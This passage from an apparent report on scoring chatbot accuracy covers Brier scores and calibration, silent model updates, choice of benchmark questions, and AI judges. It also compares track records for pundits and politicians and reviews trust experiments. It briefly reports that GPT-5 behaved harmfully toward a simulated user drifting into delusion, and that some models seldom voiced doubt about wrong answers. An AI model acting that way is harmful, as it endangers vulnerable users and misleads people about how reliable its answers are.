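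### Scoring stated confidence

Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't work for an answer like "70 per cent likely". Forecasters usually use the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A system that gives a 70 per cent chance of a central bank cutting interest rates scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts them and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50 per cent every time always scores 0.25.

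A system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If it believes the chance is q but states f, its expected score is q(1−f)² + (1−q)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals q. A system that states "90 per cent" for ten answers and gets nine right averages 0.09. If it gets only six right, it averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating "50 per cent" every time.

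The first of those systems is calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not a demanding test. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a chatbot gets 48 of 50 passport questions right and 32 of 50 tax questions. If it says "80 per cent" every time, it is calibrated over the 100 questions, and its Brier score is 0.16. If it says "96 per cent" about passports and "64 per cent" about tax, it is also calibrated, but its score improves to 0.13 because its confidence now shows the user which answers to check.

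Checking calibration takes many answers because each level of confidence needs its own sample. A tester would need about 185 answers labelled "95 per cent" to find out that such answers are right only 90 per cent of the time.

Most chatbot answers express confidence only in phrases like "probably" or "as far as I know", not as a number. Kelly and colleagues had another AI model read the exam's failed answers, and it found that Anthropic's models had voiced doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the questions they failed, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Nobody counted the hedges in the correct answers, so these figures don't show whether the hedging was a useful warning, since a model that hedges every answer doesn't help readers tell which ones are wrong.

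Kalai and colleagues suggest getting around the missing numbers by testing what they call behavioural calibration. Testers set several thresholds and see whether the system answers when its chance of being right is above each one and declines when it is below. The system doesn't have to say things like "I'm 1/365 certain", and testers can check its calibration by counting right and wrong answers.

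### One name, many systems

Unlike a newspaper columnist, who is the same person even if she changes her mind, a chatbot can keep its name through many changes of model, so last month's score may describe a system that no longer exists.

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, by asking whether each of 1,000 whole numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent, so GPT-4 was the more accurate model on this test in March but the less accurate one in June.

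Part of the reason was that GPT-4 had stopped working through the problem. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it called almost every number composite. Half the test numbers were prime, so it was right about half the time. Its score would have been near zero on a test of only primes and near perfect on a test of only composites. GPT-4 improved over the same three months on questions that required looking things up in several steps.

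Some change is noise, because the same version can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' own figures for this noise, 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. By comparison, 67.6 per cent of GPT-4's answers on one of their arithmetic tasks changed between March and June.

More recent work suggests that the problem has moved to third-party hosts of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software sends requests to a model. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first fragment of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that something behind the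 address has changed. They found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, 34 of them in open-weight models on third-party hosts and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method doesn't show whether a change made answers better or worse, but it costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, so a record-keeper could use it to decide when to rerun the full test. Regular full tests are harder to sustain. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

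Developers who pay for a fixed version may therefore get a fairly stable one, but people who use the chatbot app have no such assurance. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine vendors on what they disclose about changes after release. Seven offered both a chatbot and developer access, and none of those seven said which dated version the chatbot was using. No vendor gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model from its published evaluation. DeepSeek kept one model name for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases.

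Outsiders can sometimes tell which version of a model they are using. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy by asking eight carefully chosen questions. Such tools are much less reliable when a model has been replaced with a subtly different one.

Parts of an AI system other than the model also change. In 2025, changes to Grok's standing instructions affected its users on the social network X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16 per cent of requests to a hosted service. NewsGuard lists a user's subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations among the things that can change a chatbot's answers, so two people may be using slightly different products on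 the same day.

Testing through developer access, as Full Fact does, avoids some of this variation, but the results may not reflect how the app behaves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT on conversations with a simulated user who was drifting into delusion. GPT-4o in the app referred that user to help 40 times as often as GPT-4o through developer access. With GPT-5 through developer access, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold in August 2025, and the reverse was true in October. The study used few conversations and did not measure factual accuracy, but differences this large are a good reason not to assume that the two routes are equally accurate.

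A model's score also depends on how much computing effort it uses, so a leaderboard entry for "Claude Sonnet 5.5" would mean little without the effort setting. On Humanity's First Exam, Sonnet 5.5 got 91.7 per cent of answers right at its highest setting and 79.3 per cent at its lowest. That gap is twice as wide as the one between Sonnet at its highest setting and the top model.

A record-keeper can score each version or the brand as a whole. Version scores are cleaner, since all the answers come from one system. But they go out of date with each release, start again from a small sample and use labels that most people never see. A vendor could also shed a bad record by releasing a new version. A brand score matches the choice users make and carries over between releases, so if quality slips, the poor results stay on the vendor's record.

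A brand score's weakness is that it reacts slowly to updates. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time for ten months, and then an update lowers that to 70 per cent. Two months later, its twelve-month average is still 78 per cent, and that average alone would hide the drop for most of a year. But if testers grade 300 answers a month, the 600 answers since the update give 70 per cent, plus or minus about four points, which is enough to show that accuracy has fallen. A brand record that shows monthly scores and marks known updates is therefore nearly as useful as separate scores for each version.

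Record-keepers may also lack permission to do any of this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine vendors had terms that banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses in ways that could cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's developer access under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A fact-checking charity doesn't compete with these vendors, but it would have to trust each one to agree.

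### Who picks the questions and who marks the answers

Humanity's First Exam shows how the choice of questions shapes a score. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of AI models had failed it at least once, so their results measure how models handle known weak spots rather than how often they get everyday questions wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, a problem that hardly affects someone typing a question about winter fuel payments.

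Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, for example whether it can do their taxes, rather than how it scored on one mathematics test. He describes several reasons a score may not reflect that ability. A model may have seen the test questions in training, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores sharply. He suggests that combining many imperfect tests gives a better estimate than any one of them. That works if the tests have different flaws, but averaging won't help if models have seen the answers to all of them.

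A record-keeper can also reuse old questions, as Full Fact does, or ask new ones, as NewsGuard does. The answers to old questions can leak into training data, and new questions vary in difficulty. Using some of each makes it possible to tell whether the system got worse or the questions got harder. If accuracy on new questions drops from 80 to 65 per cent while accuracy on the old ones holds steady, the new questions were probably harder. If both drop, the system has probably got worse. Humanity's First Exam publishes 112 of its questions and holds back 432 to keep them usable.

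Questions with one right answer are hard to write. After dropping the questions that people found difficult, Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left, and they then removed 115 of those for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. The makers of other tests have been less strict. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions, had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A system that answered all 99 correctly would have scored about 84 per cent. On political claims where experts disagree about the right answer, the highest score an accurate system could get might be even lower, and nobody would know what it was.

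Someone then has to grade the answers. Grading 3,200 replies from each of 11 chatbots at five minutes apiece would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, so large tests use another AI model as the judge. These judges make mistakes, which can shrink the measured gap between systems as well as add noise. Suppose two systems are right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, and a judge overlooks half of all errors. The measured scores are then 95 and 90 per cent. This halves the gap, and detecting it takes about 430 graded answers per system instead of 200.

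A judge's mistakes do more harm when they fall unevenly across systems, because they can then reverse a ranking. Suppose one system is right 88 per cent of the time but writes so fluently that the judge misses half of its errors. It scores 94 per cent. A system that writes more plainly and is right 90 per cent of the time scores only 92 per cent if the judge misses a fifth of its errors.

How often AI judges make mistakes depends on the information they are given. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested judges by adding errors to correct reference answers in four steps. In a passage about American independence, for example, the first step moved the date from 4 July to 5 August, and by the last the colonies had broken away from Spain. A good judge should give each version a lower mark than the one before. Methods that split an answer into separate claims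 and checked each against the reference tracked the decline better than models that gave only an overall verdict. The experiments date from 2025, and current judges are probably better. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that AI judges missed planted errors in more than half of cases on average, and did better when given a reference answer.

Automated marking can be very good when answers are short and can be compared with a reference answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked Humanity's First Exam this way. When Kelly and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3 per cent of them as possibly right. The review did not cover the answers marked correct, so it does not show how many wrong answers Gemini accepted. A record-keeper would want to check a random sample of both groups.

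Human markers are also an imperfect standard. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two research assistants rated chatbot replies for qualities such as flattery and pushback. Their ratings correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed more closely with the automated judge than with the other. It is much easier to agree on whether a reply gave the correct date for Election Day than on whether it was flattering. A record limited to such easily checked facts will be more reliable, though it will cover less of what people ask.

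### One try or sixteen

To measure consistency, Humanity's First Exam groups its 544 questions into 136 families of four, such as the same puzzle with different names or colours. The researchers asked each model every question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 per cent of single answers and 92.4 per cent of families right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2 per cent of single answers and 63.0 per cent of families right, so the gap between the two models was under seven points on single answers and 29 points on families. Kelly and colleagues note that a wider gap on families is expected, because one wrong answer among the 16 fails the whole family.

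Astra's family score is higher than its single-answer score would suggest. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Accepting any correct answer from four tries at a question raised Astra's score by just 0.1 of a point, but raised Sonnet 5.5's score at its lowest effort setting from 79.3 to 86.4 per cent.

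Asking a system the same question again may expose a mistake if its answers vary, but if it is wrong every time, asking again only makes the user more confident in a false answer. For those consistent errors, a record that names the system's weak topics would be more useful. Across all the models in the exam, consistent failures and inconsistent answers each accounted for about half of the shortfall in family scores.

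Which score a user needs depends on the task. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about a pension needs single-try accuracy, and the family score would make the difference between Astra and Opus look far larger than it is for them. A company that wants a system to process invoices all day without supervision should care more about the family score. The researchers tested the models without search or other tools, so neither score comes from a finished product.

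Repeating questions to measure consistency leaves room for fewer different questions. A tester who can grade 600 answers a month could ask 600 questions once or 100 questions six times. If repeated answers to the same question agree closely, with a correlation of 0.8, the second plan would measure average accuracy only as precisely as asking 120 different questions once each.

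## Do people hold pundits, forecasters and politicians to their records?

A public accuracy record can change which sources people choose only if they want to know how accurate those sources are. Researchers and amateurs scored pundits, professional forecasters and politicians long before anyone scored chatbots, and a few also looked at what audiences did with the scores.

### What the scores of pundits showed

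Starting in the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting predictions about political and economic events from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question offered three outcomes, such as a government coming out of the next election stronger, weaker or about the same, and the expert divided ten points among them. Dan Gardner and Tetlock put the total at some 28,000 predictions in their essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011).

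Tetlock scored the experts for calibration and for discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. A rule that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and statistical models did much better. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the general public, did far worse than the experts. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said the major finding was overconfidence. When experts were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster with that habit would get a Brier score no better than that of someone who always said "50 per cent".

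The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is too harsh. His *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, on Bet On It, argues that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Collins gives the example that no question let an expert earn credit for knowing that GDP would not grow by a million per cent. This is a good objection to the comparison with the chimp, but it matters less for the more-of-the-same rule, which was tested on the same hard questions and still beat the experts.

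Qualifications and years of experience made little difference to the scores, but style of thinking did. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs" and those who piece together many kinds of evidence "foxes". Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, partly because they changed their minds more readily. After a surprise, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 per cent as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent.

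Hedgehogs make better television guests. Tetlock asks the interviewer to imagine a producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who sees forces pulling both ways and expects little change. The producer will book the first. According to Louis Menand's review of Tetlock's book, quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, Tetlock claims that better-known and more frequently quoted experts made less reliable guesses.

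Viewers can see right away how confident a guest is, but may have to wait years to find out whether the prediction was right. Tetlock's project measured how much audiences could gain from seeing experts' records, but the experts took part anonymously, so viewers could not look up anyone's score.

In 2011, five students at Hamilton College, in New York State, published *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues), which scored named people on their predictions. They took a random sample of widely read newspaper columnists and regular guests on Sunday political talk shows. They then searched columns and transcripts from September 2007 to December 2008, a period that included Barack Obama's first election as president, for predictions they could check. Two students read each person's words separately, then agreed on a list of predictions.

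A correct prediction earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and a hedged one earned nothing. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. Paul Krugman, the economist and *New York Times* columnist, scored highest, with 15 right, one wrong and one hedged, which gives (15 − 1)/17 × 10, or 8.2. The syndicated columnist Cal Thomas scored lowest, at −8.7, with one right and 14 wrong.

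Hamilton College's announcement reported 472 predictions by 26 people, of whom nine did better than a coin toss, 14 did about the same, and two did worse. Those groups add up to 25 people, not 26. The students' own tables give different numbers, and most of the difference seems to come from hedged predictions.

| | Better than a coin toss | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The college's announcement | 9 | 14 | 2 |
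| Students' tables, with hedges counted as misses | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| Same predictions, with hedges left out | 9 | 15 | 2 |

The last row uses a standard one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The conservative columnist George Will was right 18 times and wrong 14 times, and he hedged 16 times. The students' test counts the hedges against him, which puts him significantly below a coin toss even though he was right more often than wrong. A coin toss always gives an answer, so the fairer comparison uses only the predictions he committed to. Leaving out the hedges changes the verdict on five of the 26 people. Testers face the same difficulty when a chatbot says "I don't know".

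The ranking also depended a lot on who won the election. Ed Rendell, Chuck Schumer and Nancy Pelosi, all Democratic politicians, scored well largely by predicting success for their own party in a year when it did very well. Senator Lindsey Graham, a close friend of the losing candidate John McCain, repeatedly predicted a McCain victory in different forms and was wrong on 27 of 41 predictions. Because those errors were related, they reveal much less about his accuracy than errors on 27 different subjects would. In 2010, when the Republicans made large gains in Congress, the same habits could easily have produced the opposite ranking.

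Many of the correct predictions were also easy. The *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd got credit for saying that the United States would have a lot of troops in Iraq for a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday Mantic Matt Y* points out that a forecaster can reach any score he likes by predicting every day, with 100 per cent confidence, that the sun will come up tomorrow. The post praises Matthew Yglesias, an American journalist, for publishing numerical forecasts each year, but says that his score at the end of the year will mean nothing by itself because nobody else has answered the same questions at the same time.

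### Did anyone's audience change?

Donaldson and colleagues called their work a "consumer report" and hoped that it would make citizens choosier. Several people have built websites with the same hope. Hayes's *Pundit Accountability Project* (2008) welcomed one that collected video clips of pundits' predictions so that users could compare them with what happened. Its first list of 23 pundits was a poor basis for a fair record, because it consisted mostly of those who had been wrong most consistently. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski looked for a site that tracked expert predictions on every subject, found none, and announced his own in Idle Words' *Wrong Tomorrow* (2009). One site that came close, Punditwatch, had "died a quiet death" the previous September.

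PunditTracker followed, and its co-founder Sanjay Ayer explained it on KUOW radio in *Grading The Predictions Of Pundits*. More recently, All-In Predictions (2025) checks forecasts by the hosts of one podcast, including a June 2020 forecast that no government could tolerate another lockdown.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these sites reduced a pundit's readership. Of the people at the bottom of the Hamilton table, Thomas was still writing his column more than a decade later, and voters re-elected Graham in 2014 and 2020. This is weak evidence on the question, because few of their readers or voters are likely to have seen the students' scores, and people do not choose senators for their forecasting skill.

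Robin Hanson, an economist who replied to Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound, heard from a well-connected reporter that a large media firm in the Washington area had recently dropped a big project to collect pundits' track records. The supposed reason was that readers weren't interested, but this account is second-hand, and the firm may have had others.

Hanson argues that accuracy is a small part of what people want from a pundit. They read columnists for entertainment and for something clever to repeat, and they enjoy siding with an impressive person who shares their outlook. A hedgehog with one clear idea is easier to quote and side with. If Hanson is right, even a perfect record that was free to read would have few readers. His explanation fits passing the time with a chatbot much better than it fits asking one a practical question, such as whether a winter fuel payment has to be paid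 back, because someone asking that wants the right answer.

Sport is a useful check on Hanson's explanation, because fans say they care about results and the results arrive within days. The economists Jadrian Wooten and Ben Smith compared sports pundits' predictions with their Twitter follower counts. According to Religion News Service, they found that perfect accuracy would raise a pundit's popularity by 3.5 per cent, while constant confidence would raise it by 17 per cent. Fans could see confidence in every tweet, but they would have had to keep count for months to find the most accurate pundit.

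In some jobs a bad record does have consequences. The Week's *Pundits can be wrong, just not boring* quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who says people quickly forget media pundits' mistakes, while stock analysts are more likely to lose their jobs if they are wrong. An analyst's employer has money at stake and can easily check every forecast against prices, whereas a newspaper editor loses nothing obvious when a columnist gets an election wrong.

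### When a record beats confidence

These cases leave it unclear whether audiences ignore records or never see them. Laboratory experiments can distinguish these possibilities because researchers control what each person knows about an adviser.

In a typical experiment, a participant estimates something, such as the year of a historical event, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise the first answer. The weight that the participant gives the advice is

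(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

In a series of studies published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. If someone guesses 1850, is told 1890 and settles on 1860, they have moved 10 years out of a possible 40, so they have given the advice a weight of 0.25. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people quickly work out which advisers are good, and that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. So people do use an adviser's record when they can see how the answers turn out, but they still strongly prefer their own first guess.

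In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues used imaginary trials to test how confidence and errors together affect a witness's credibility. People generally find confident witnesses more believable, but participants held a mistake more against a witness who had been sure of the mistaken detail than against one who had been unsure. The less confident witness could end up more credible. Participants were in effect judging the witnesses' calibration.

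Those participants learned of the error without having to look for it. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun varied how easily participants could find out how accurate advisers were. When participants found out, confident and accurate advisers did best, and confident but inaccurate ones got low marks for credibility. When the information was unavailable or cost something to get, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants who could buy data on an adviser's past performance were less interested in buying it the more confident the adviser was.

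This is a problem for any record that people have to look up. Confident but inaccurate sources most need their records checked, and their confidence discourages people from checking. Chatbots may well have the same effect, since many of those that Kelly and colleagues tested seldom expressed doubt about the questions they got wrong.

The experiments with advisers also favoured the use of track records in some ways. Participants saw only a few advisers, each with a clear score on the kind of question they were about to answer, and had no prior loyalty to any of them. A newspaper reader, by contrast, has followed a favourite columnist for years and may agree with her about most things.

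### Tournaments, where past scores choose the forecasters

In forecasting tournaments, organisers use past scores to decide whom to listen to. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a contest for five teams to predict political and economic events. Tetlock's team, Good Judgment, planned to have statisticians combine the forecasts of 2,400 volunteers into one.

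The design removes most of the faults in the Hamilton scores. The organisers set the questions, so forecasters can't raise their scores by choosing easy predictions. Forecasters give probabilities instead of phrases such as "could well", so the organisers can use a Brier score or a similar measure. Everyone forecasts the same events, so the organisers can rank them.

After each year, Good Judgment grouped roughly the top 2 per cent of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. Luck would put some people in the top 2 per cent even if everyone were equally skilled, so the next year's questions were the real test of skill. The superforecasters kept their lead on those. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the project had changed his view of his earlier results because it suggested that people can identify and cultivate forecasting talent.

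Good Judgment's statisticians also used the records when they combined forecasts, giving more weight to people with better past scores. The simplest method is a weighted average. For example, when one forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance and another, with a much worse record, gives it 40 per cent, a plain average is 60 per cent. If the first forecaster has three times the weight, the weighted average is (3 × 80 + 1 × 40)/4, or 70 per cent. For years, Metaculus published a forecast of this kind alongside its ordinary community forecast.

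Averaging forecasts already removes many errors, so weighting them by record adds less than one might expect. Collins notes that in Tetlock's original data, the average of all the foxes' forecasts beat about 70 per cent of individual foxes. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes pointed in different directions and cancelled out. Records matter most to people who can follow only one or two sources, such as most newspaper readers and most chatbot users.

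In a tournament, the person who wants a forecast sees a single number and doesn't need to know that any records exist. The organisers have already looked up the records, and their formula doesn't favour forecasters for sounding confident. This removes nearly all of the six steps that a record has to get through when it relies on user choice.

Many organisations, however, don't want accurate forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who as a young statistician in the Second World War found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He warned his superiors and was told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes". Hanson has tried to sell companies internal markets in which employees bet on things like sales and completion dates. He says the companies rarely doubt that the markets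 are cheap and accurate, but usually don't want them anyway. He suspects managers would rather not have a record showing that respected colleagues doubted a project. Hanson's account may be biased because he was trying to sell the markets, but it is consistent with Arrow's.

Hanson also points out that television stations don't usually choose weather presenters for their accuracy. Yet Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals studied, and credit their habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after clear, quick feedback. Evidently, forecasters can learn from their accuracy scores even when their audience ignores those scores.

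### Politicians and their fact-checks

Since the 2000s, organisations such as PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker have rated thousands of statements by politicians, so voters get to see scores that readers of pundits do not. Researchers have run large experiments to test how the ratings affect people's belief in the statements and their support for the politicians.

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* reports two experiments that Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The first concerned Donald Trump's suggestion, in his speech to the Republican convention, that violent crime was rising sharply, although FBI figures showed a long decline. About 4,200 people each read one of five articles. One was about birdwatching, and another reported Trump's claims without comment. A third added a fact-check with the FBI figures. A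 fourth included the fact-check and a reply from Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures, and in the fifth he also accused the FBI of political bias.

The fact-check changed what people believed about crime, including Trump's supporters. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that crime had risen a lot, the average among Trump supporters in one of the two samples fell from 4.17 to 3.31. The campaign chairman's replies raised it again by only about a third of a point. But any change in the supporters' opinion of Trump was too small to distinguish from chance. Supporters also rated the article as less accurate when it contained the fact-check, even though its figures changed their beliefs.

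In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to watch the first televised debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton, and questioned them as soon as it ended. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half the participants then read that unemployment had fallen in both states. Again the correction made both candidates' supporters more accurate. Five days later, Trump's supporters who had read the correction were a little less likely to say that he had won the debate, but no less likely to plan to vote for him.

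The first experiment found no clear change in Trump's rating among his supporters, but it does not rule one out. On a five-point scale, the estimated change was −0.10 in one sample and −0.21 in the other. The second sample's margin of error allows for a fall of nearly half a point, which a campaign would notice.

A much larger study makes a fall of that size look unlikely. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments with 17,681 participants in the last two months of the 2020 campaign. They tested 21 widely circulating false claims, showing some people the claim alone and others the claim followed by PolitiFact's fact-check. The fact-checks cut false belief by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. Feelings towards the politicians and groups concerned moved by less than a quarter of a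 point on a similar scale. The study is a limited test of accountability, though, because much of the material was Facebook posts and fake news articles about politicians, and voters have no reason to think less of politicians when someone else lies about them.

One fact-check is also weak evidence of a person's overall accuracy. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that 20 per cent or 60 per cent of a politician's checked claims are false. After one false rating, the chance of the higher figure is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. After a summary with 12 false ratings out of 20, it is above 99.9 per cent. Readers could in principle compile such a summary from single ratings, but they would have to remember the ratings, and memory fades. Coppock and colleagues found that about two thirds of a fact-check's effect on belief remained after a week, and half after more than two weeks.

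People don't readily generalise from one correction. Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks of false claims about fraud in Arizona's 2022 election for governor. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs about that election, but the researchers found no evidence that participants applied the lesson to American elections in general.

A summary of a politician's fact-check ratings is the closest thing in politics to a public track record. *Counting the Pinocchios* (Agadjanian, Bakhru and colleagues, 2019) reports three survey experiments on two prominent elected officials. Some participants saw a negative rating of one statement, and others saw a summary of the ratings that an official's statements had received over time. Participants then said how accurate they thought the official's statements were and how favourably they viewed him or her. The summaries had a greater effect than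 the single ratings. Members of the official's own party did not consistently resist the summary more than supporters of the other party did, which is surprising because people usually defend their own side.

Brendan Nyhan worked on both these experiments and the 2016 ones, so differences between researchers are unlikely to explain the different results. The format probably explains some of the difference, since voters who forgive one false claim may find a long list of them harder to excuse.

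*They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, a 2020 study by Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues, tested whether people think less of politicians who make false statements. Participants rated Republican and Democratic politicians before and after learning which of their statements were true. When true and false statements came in equal numbers, participants stopped believing the false ones but liked the politician as much as before. When false statements clearly outnumbered true ones, participants liked the politician less, whichever party the politician belonged to, but the drop was extremely small.

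Both studies suggest that people respond more to a politician's overall proportion of true and false statements than to any single error, and that a politician with a poor proportion can lose some goodwill. Neither gives much reason to expect voters to switch sides. Most voters have only two serious candidates and care about taxes, abortion or immigration as well as honesty, so even those who accept the score may sensibly vote for the less truthful candidate. Someone choosing between two free chatbots gives up far less by switching, and the choice is less tied to their political identity.

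These summaries also rely on a biased sample, which would be a serious flaw in an AI test. Fact-checkers choose statements that look doubtful, and Nyhan and colleagues cite a count in which PolitiFact and the Fact Checker rated more than 60 per cent of the claims they checked as mostly or totally false. A politician with a rating of 60 per cent false may be quite truthful in the hundreds of ordinary statements that nobody checked. Nyhan, in *New Monkey Cage*, concedes that the statements are not a random sample but still recommends the format as a way to discourage politicians from repeating falsehoods. That makes sense, because politicians who expect a summary may choose their words more carefully. The summaries are less useful to voters comparing two candidates, because the fact-checkers may have picked more doubtful claims from one than from the other.

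In all these experiments the researchers showed participants the ratings, but in ordinary life people have to come across them. Coppock and colleagues chose fact-checks that were getting relatively heavy traffic on PolitiFact's website in the autumn of 2020. Over eight weeks, fact-checks of claims that suited Republicans averaged about 139,000 page views, and fact-checks of claims that suited Democrats averaged about 45,000. About 158 million Americans voted that year, so even if every view had come from a different voter, the average fact-check in the more popular group would have reached fewer than one voter in a thousand.

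## What happens when people are shown an AI system's accuracy?

In experiments, researchers display an accuracy figure beside an AI system's answers, then record how often people follow those answers and how often people's final answers are correct. In most of these experiments, the figure changes how much people follow the system, but it seldom improves their final answers.

Many of the experiments predate chatbots and use prediction models, which are programs trained on past cases to answer one narrow question, such as whether to approve a loan. Researchers can easily check these models' yes-or-no answers, so the results are clear, but they apply only partly to chatbots.

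### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict the outcomes of speed dates. For each of 40 dates, participants read about a real person and how much that person had liked the date, and guessed whether the person wanted to meet again. Then they saw a model's answer and could change their own.

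Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been correct on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of a large set of earlier cases. These figures were true, since the researchers had built four models and tested them on 500 such cases. But all four models gave the same answers on the 40 dates in the experiment, so only the stated figure could make the groups behave differently. After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent.

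Before that screen appeared, participants who had read 90 or 95 per cent followed the model more often than the rest. Those who had read 60 or 70 per cent behaved much like those who had read nothing. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1 per cent of the variation between participants (η², or eta squared) in how often they switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it. After the halfway screen, it accounted for 1.4 per cent. For how often people's final answers matched the model's, the share fell from 3.6 to 0.7 per cent. Both effects were modest at first and shrank by about four fifths after the screen. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

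In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), participants' final answers matched the model's about 75 per cent of the time when they saw no accuracy figure. Stating an accuracy of 90 or 95 per cent raised that only to about 80 per cent. A participant who believed the 95 per cent figure and had no special talent for judging other people's dates should have matched the model almost every time.

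Yin and colleagues ran two more experiments with other levels of observed accuracy. In one, with 757 people, the model was right about either all of the first 20 dates or only 11 of them. People who had read "90 per cent" followed the model more than people who had read "60 per cent" when it got all 20 right, but not when it got 11 right. The other experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50 and 90 per cent, and the stated figure still affected how much people followed the model when it got 11 of 20 right. This may be because 50 per cent accuracy on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin toss, which is harder to overlook than 60 per cent.

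In the first experiment, every group followed the model more after seeing the halfway screen, including those who had read 95 per cent and had just learned that the model scored 80. If they had been comparing the model with its advertised accuracy, they should have followed it less. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well. The one exception came in another experiment, where participants who had read 90 per cent and then saw 55 did not follow the model more, even if their own scores were lower.

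A published record shows only the AI system's accuracy. To compare it with her own, someone who learns that a chatbot gets 80 per cent of tax questions right still has to guess how often she would be right without it.

### Why following more does not always help

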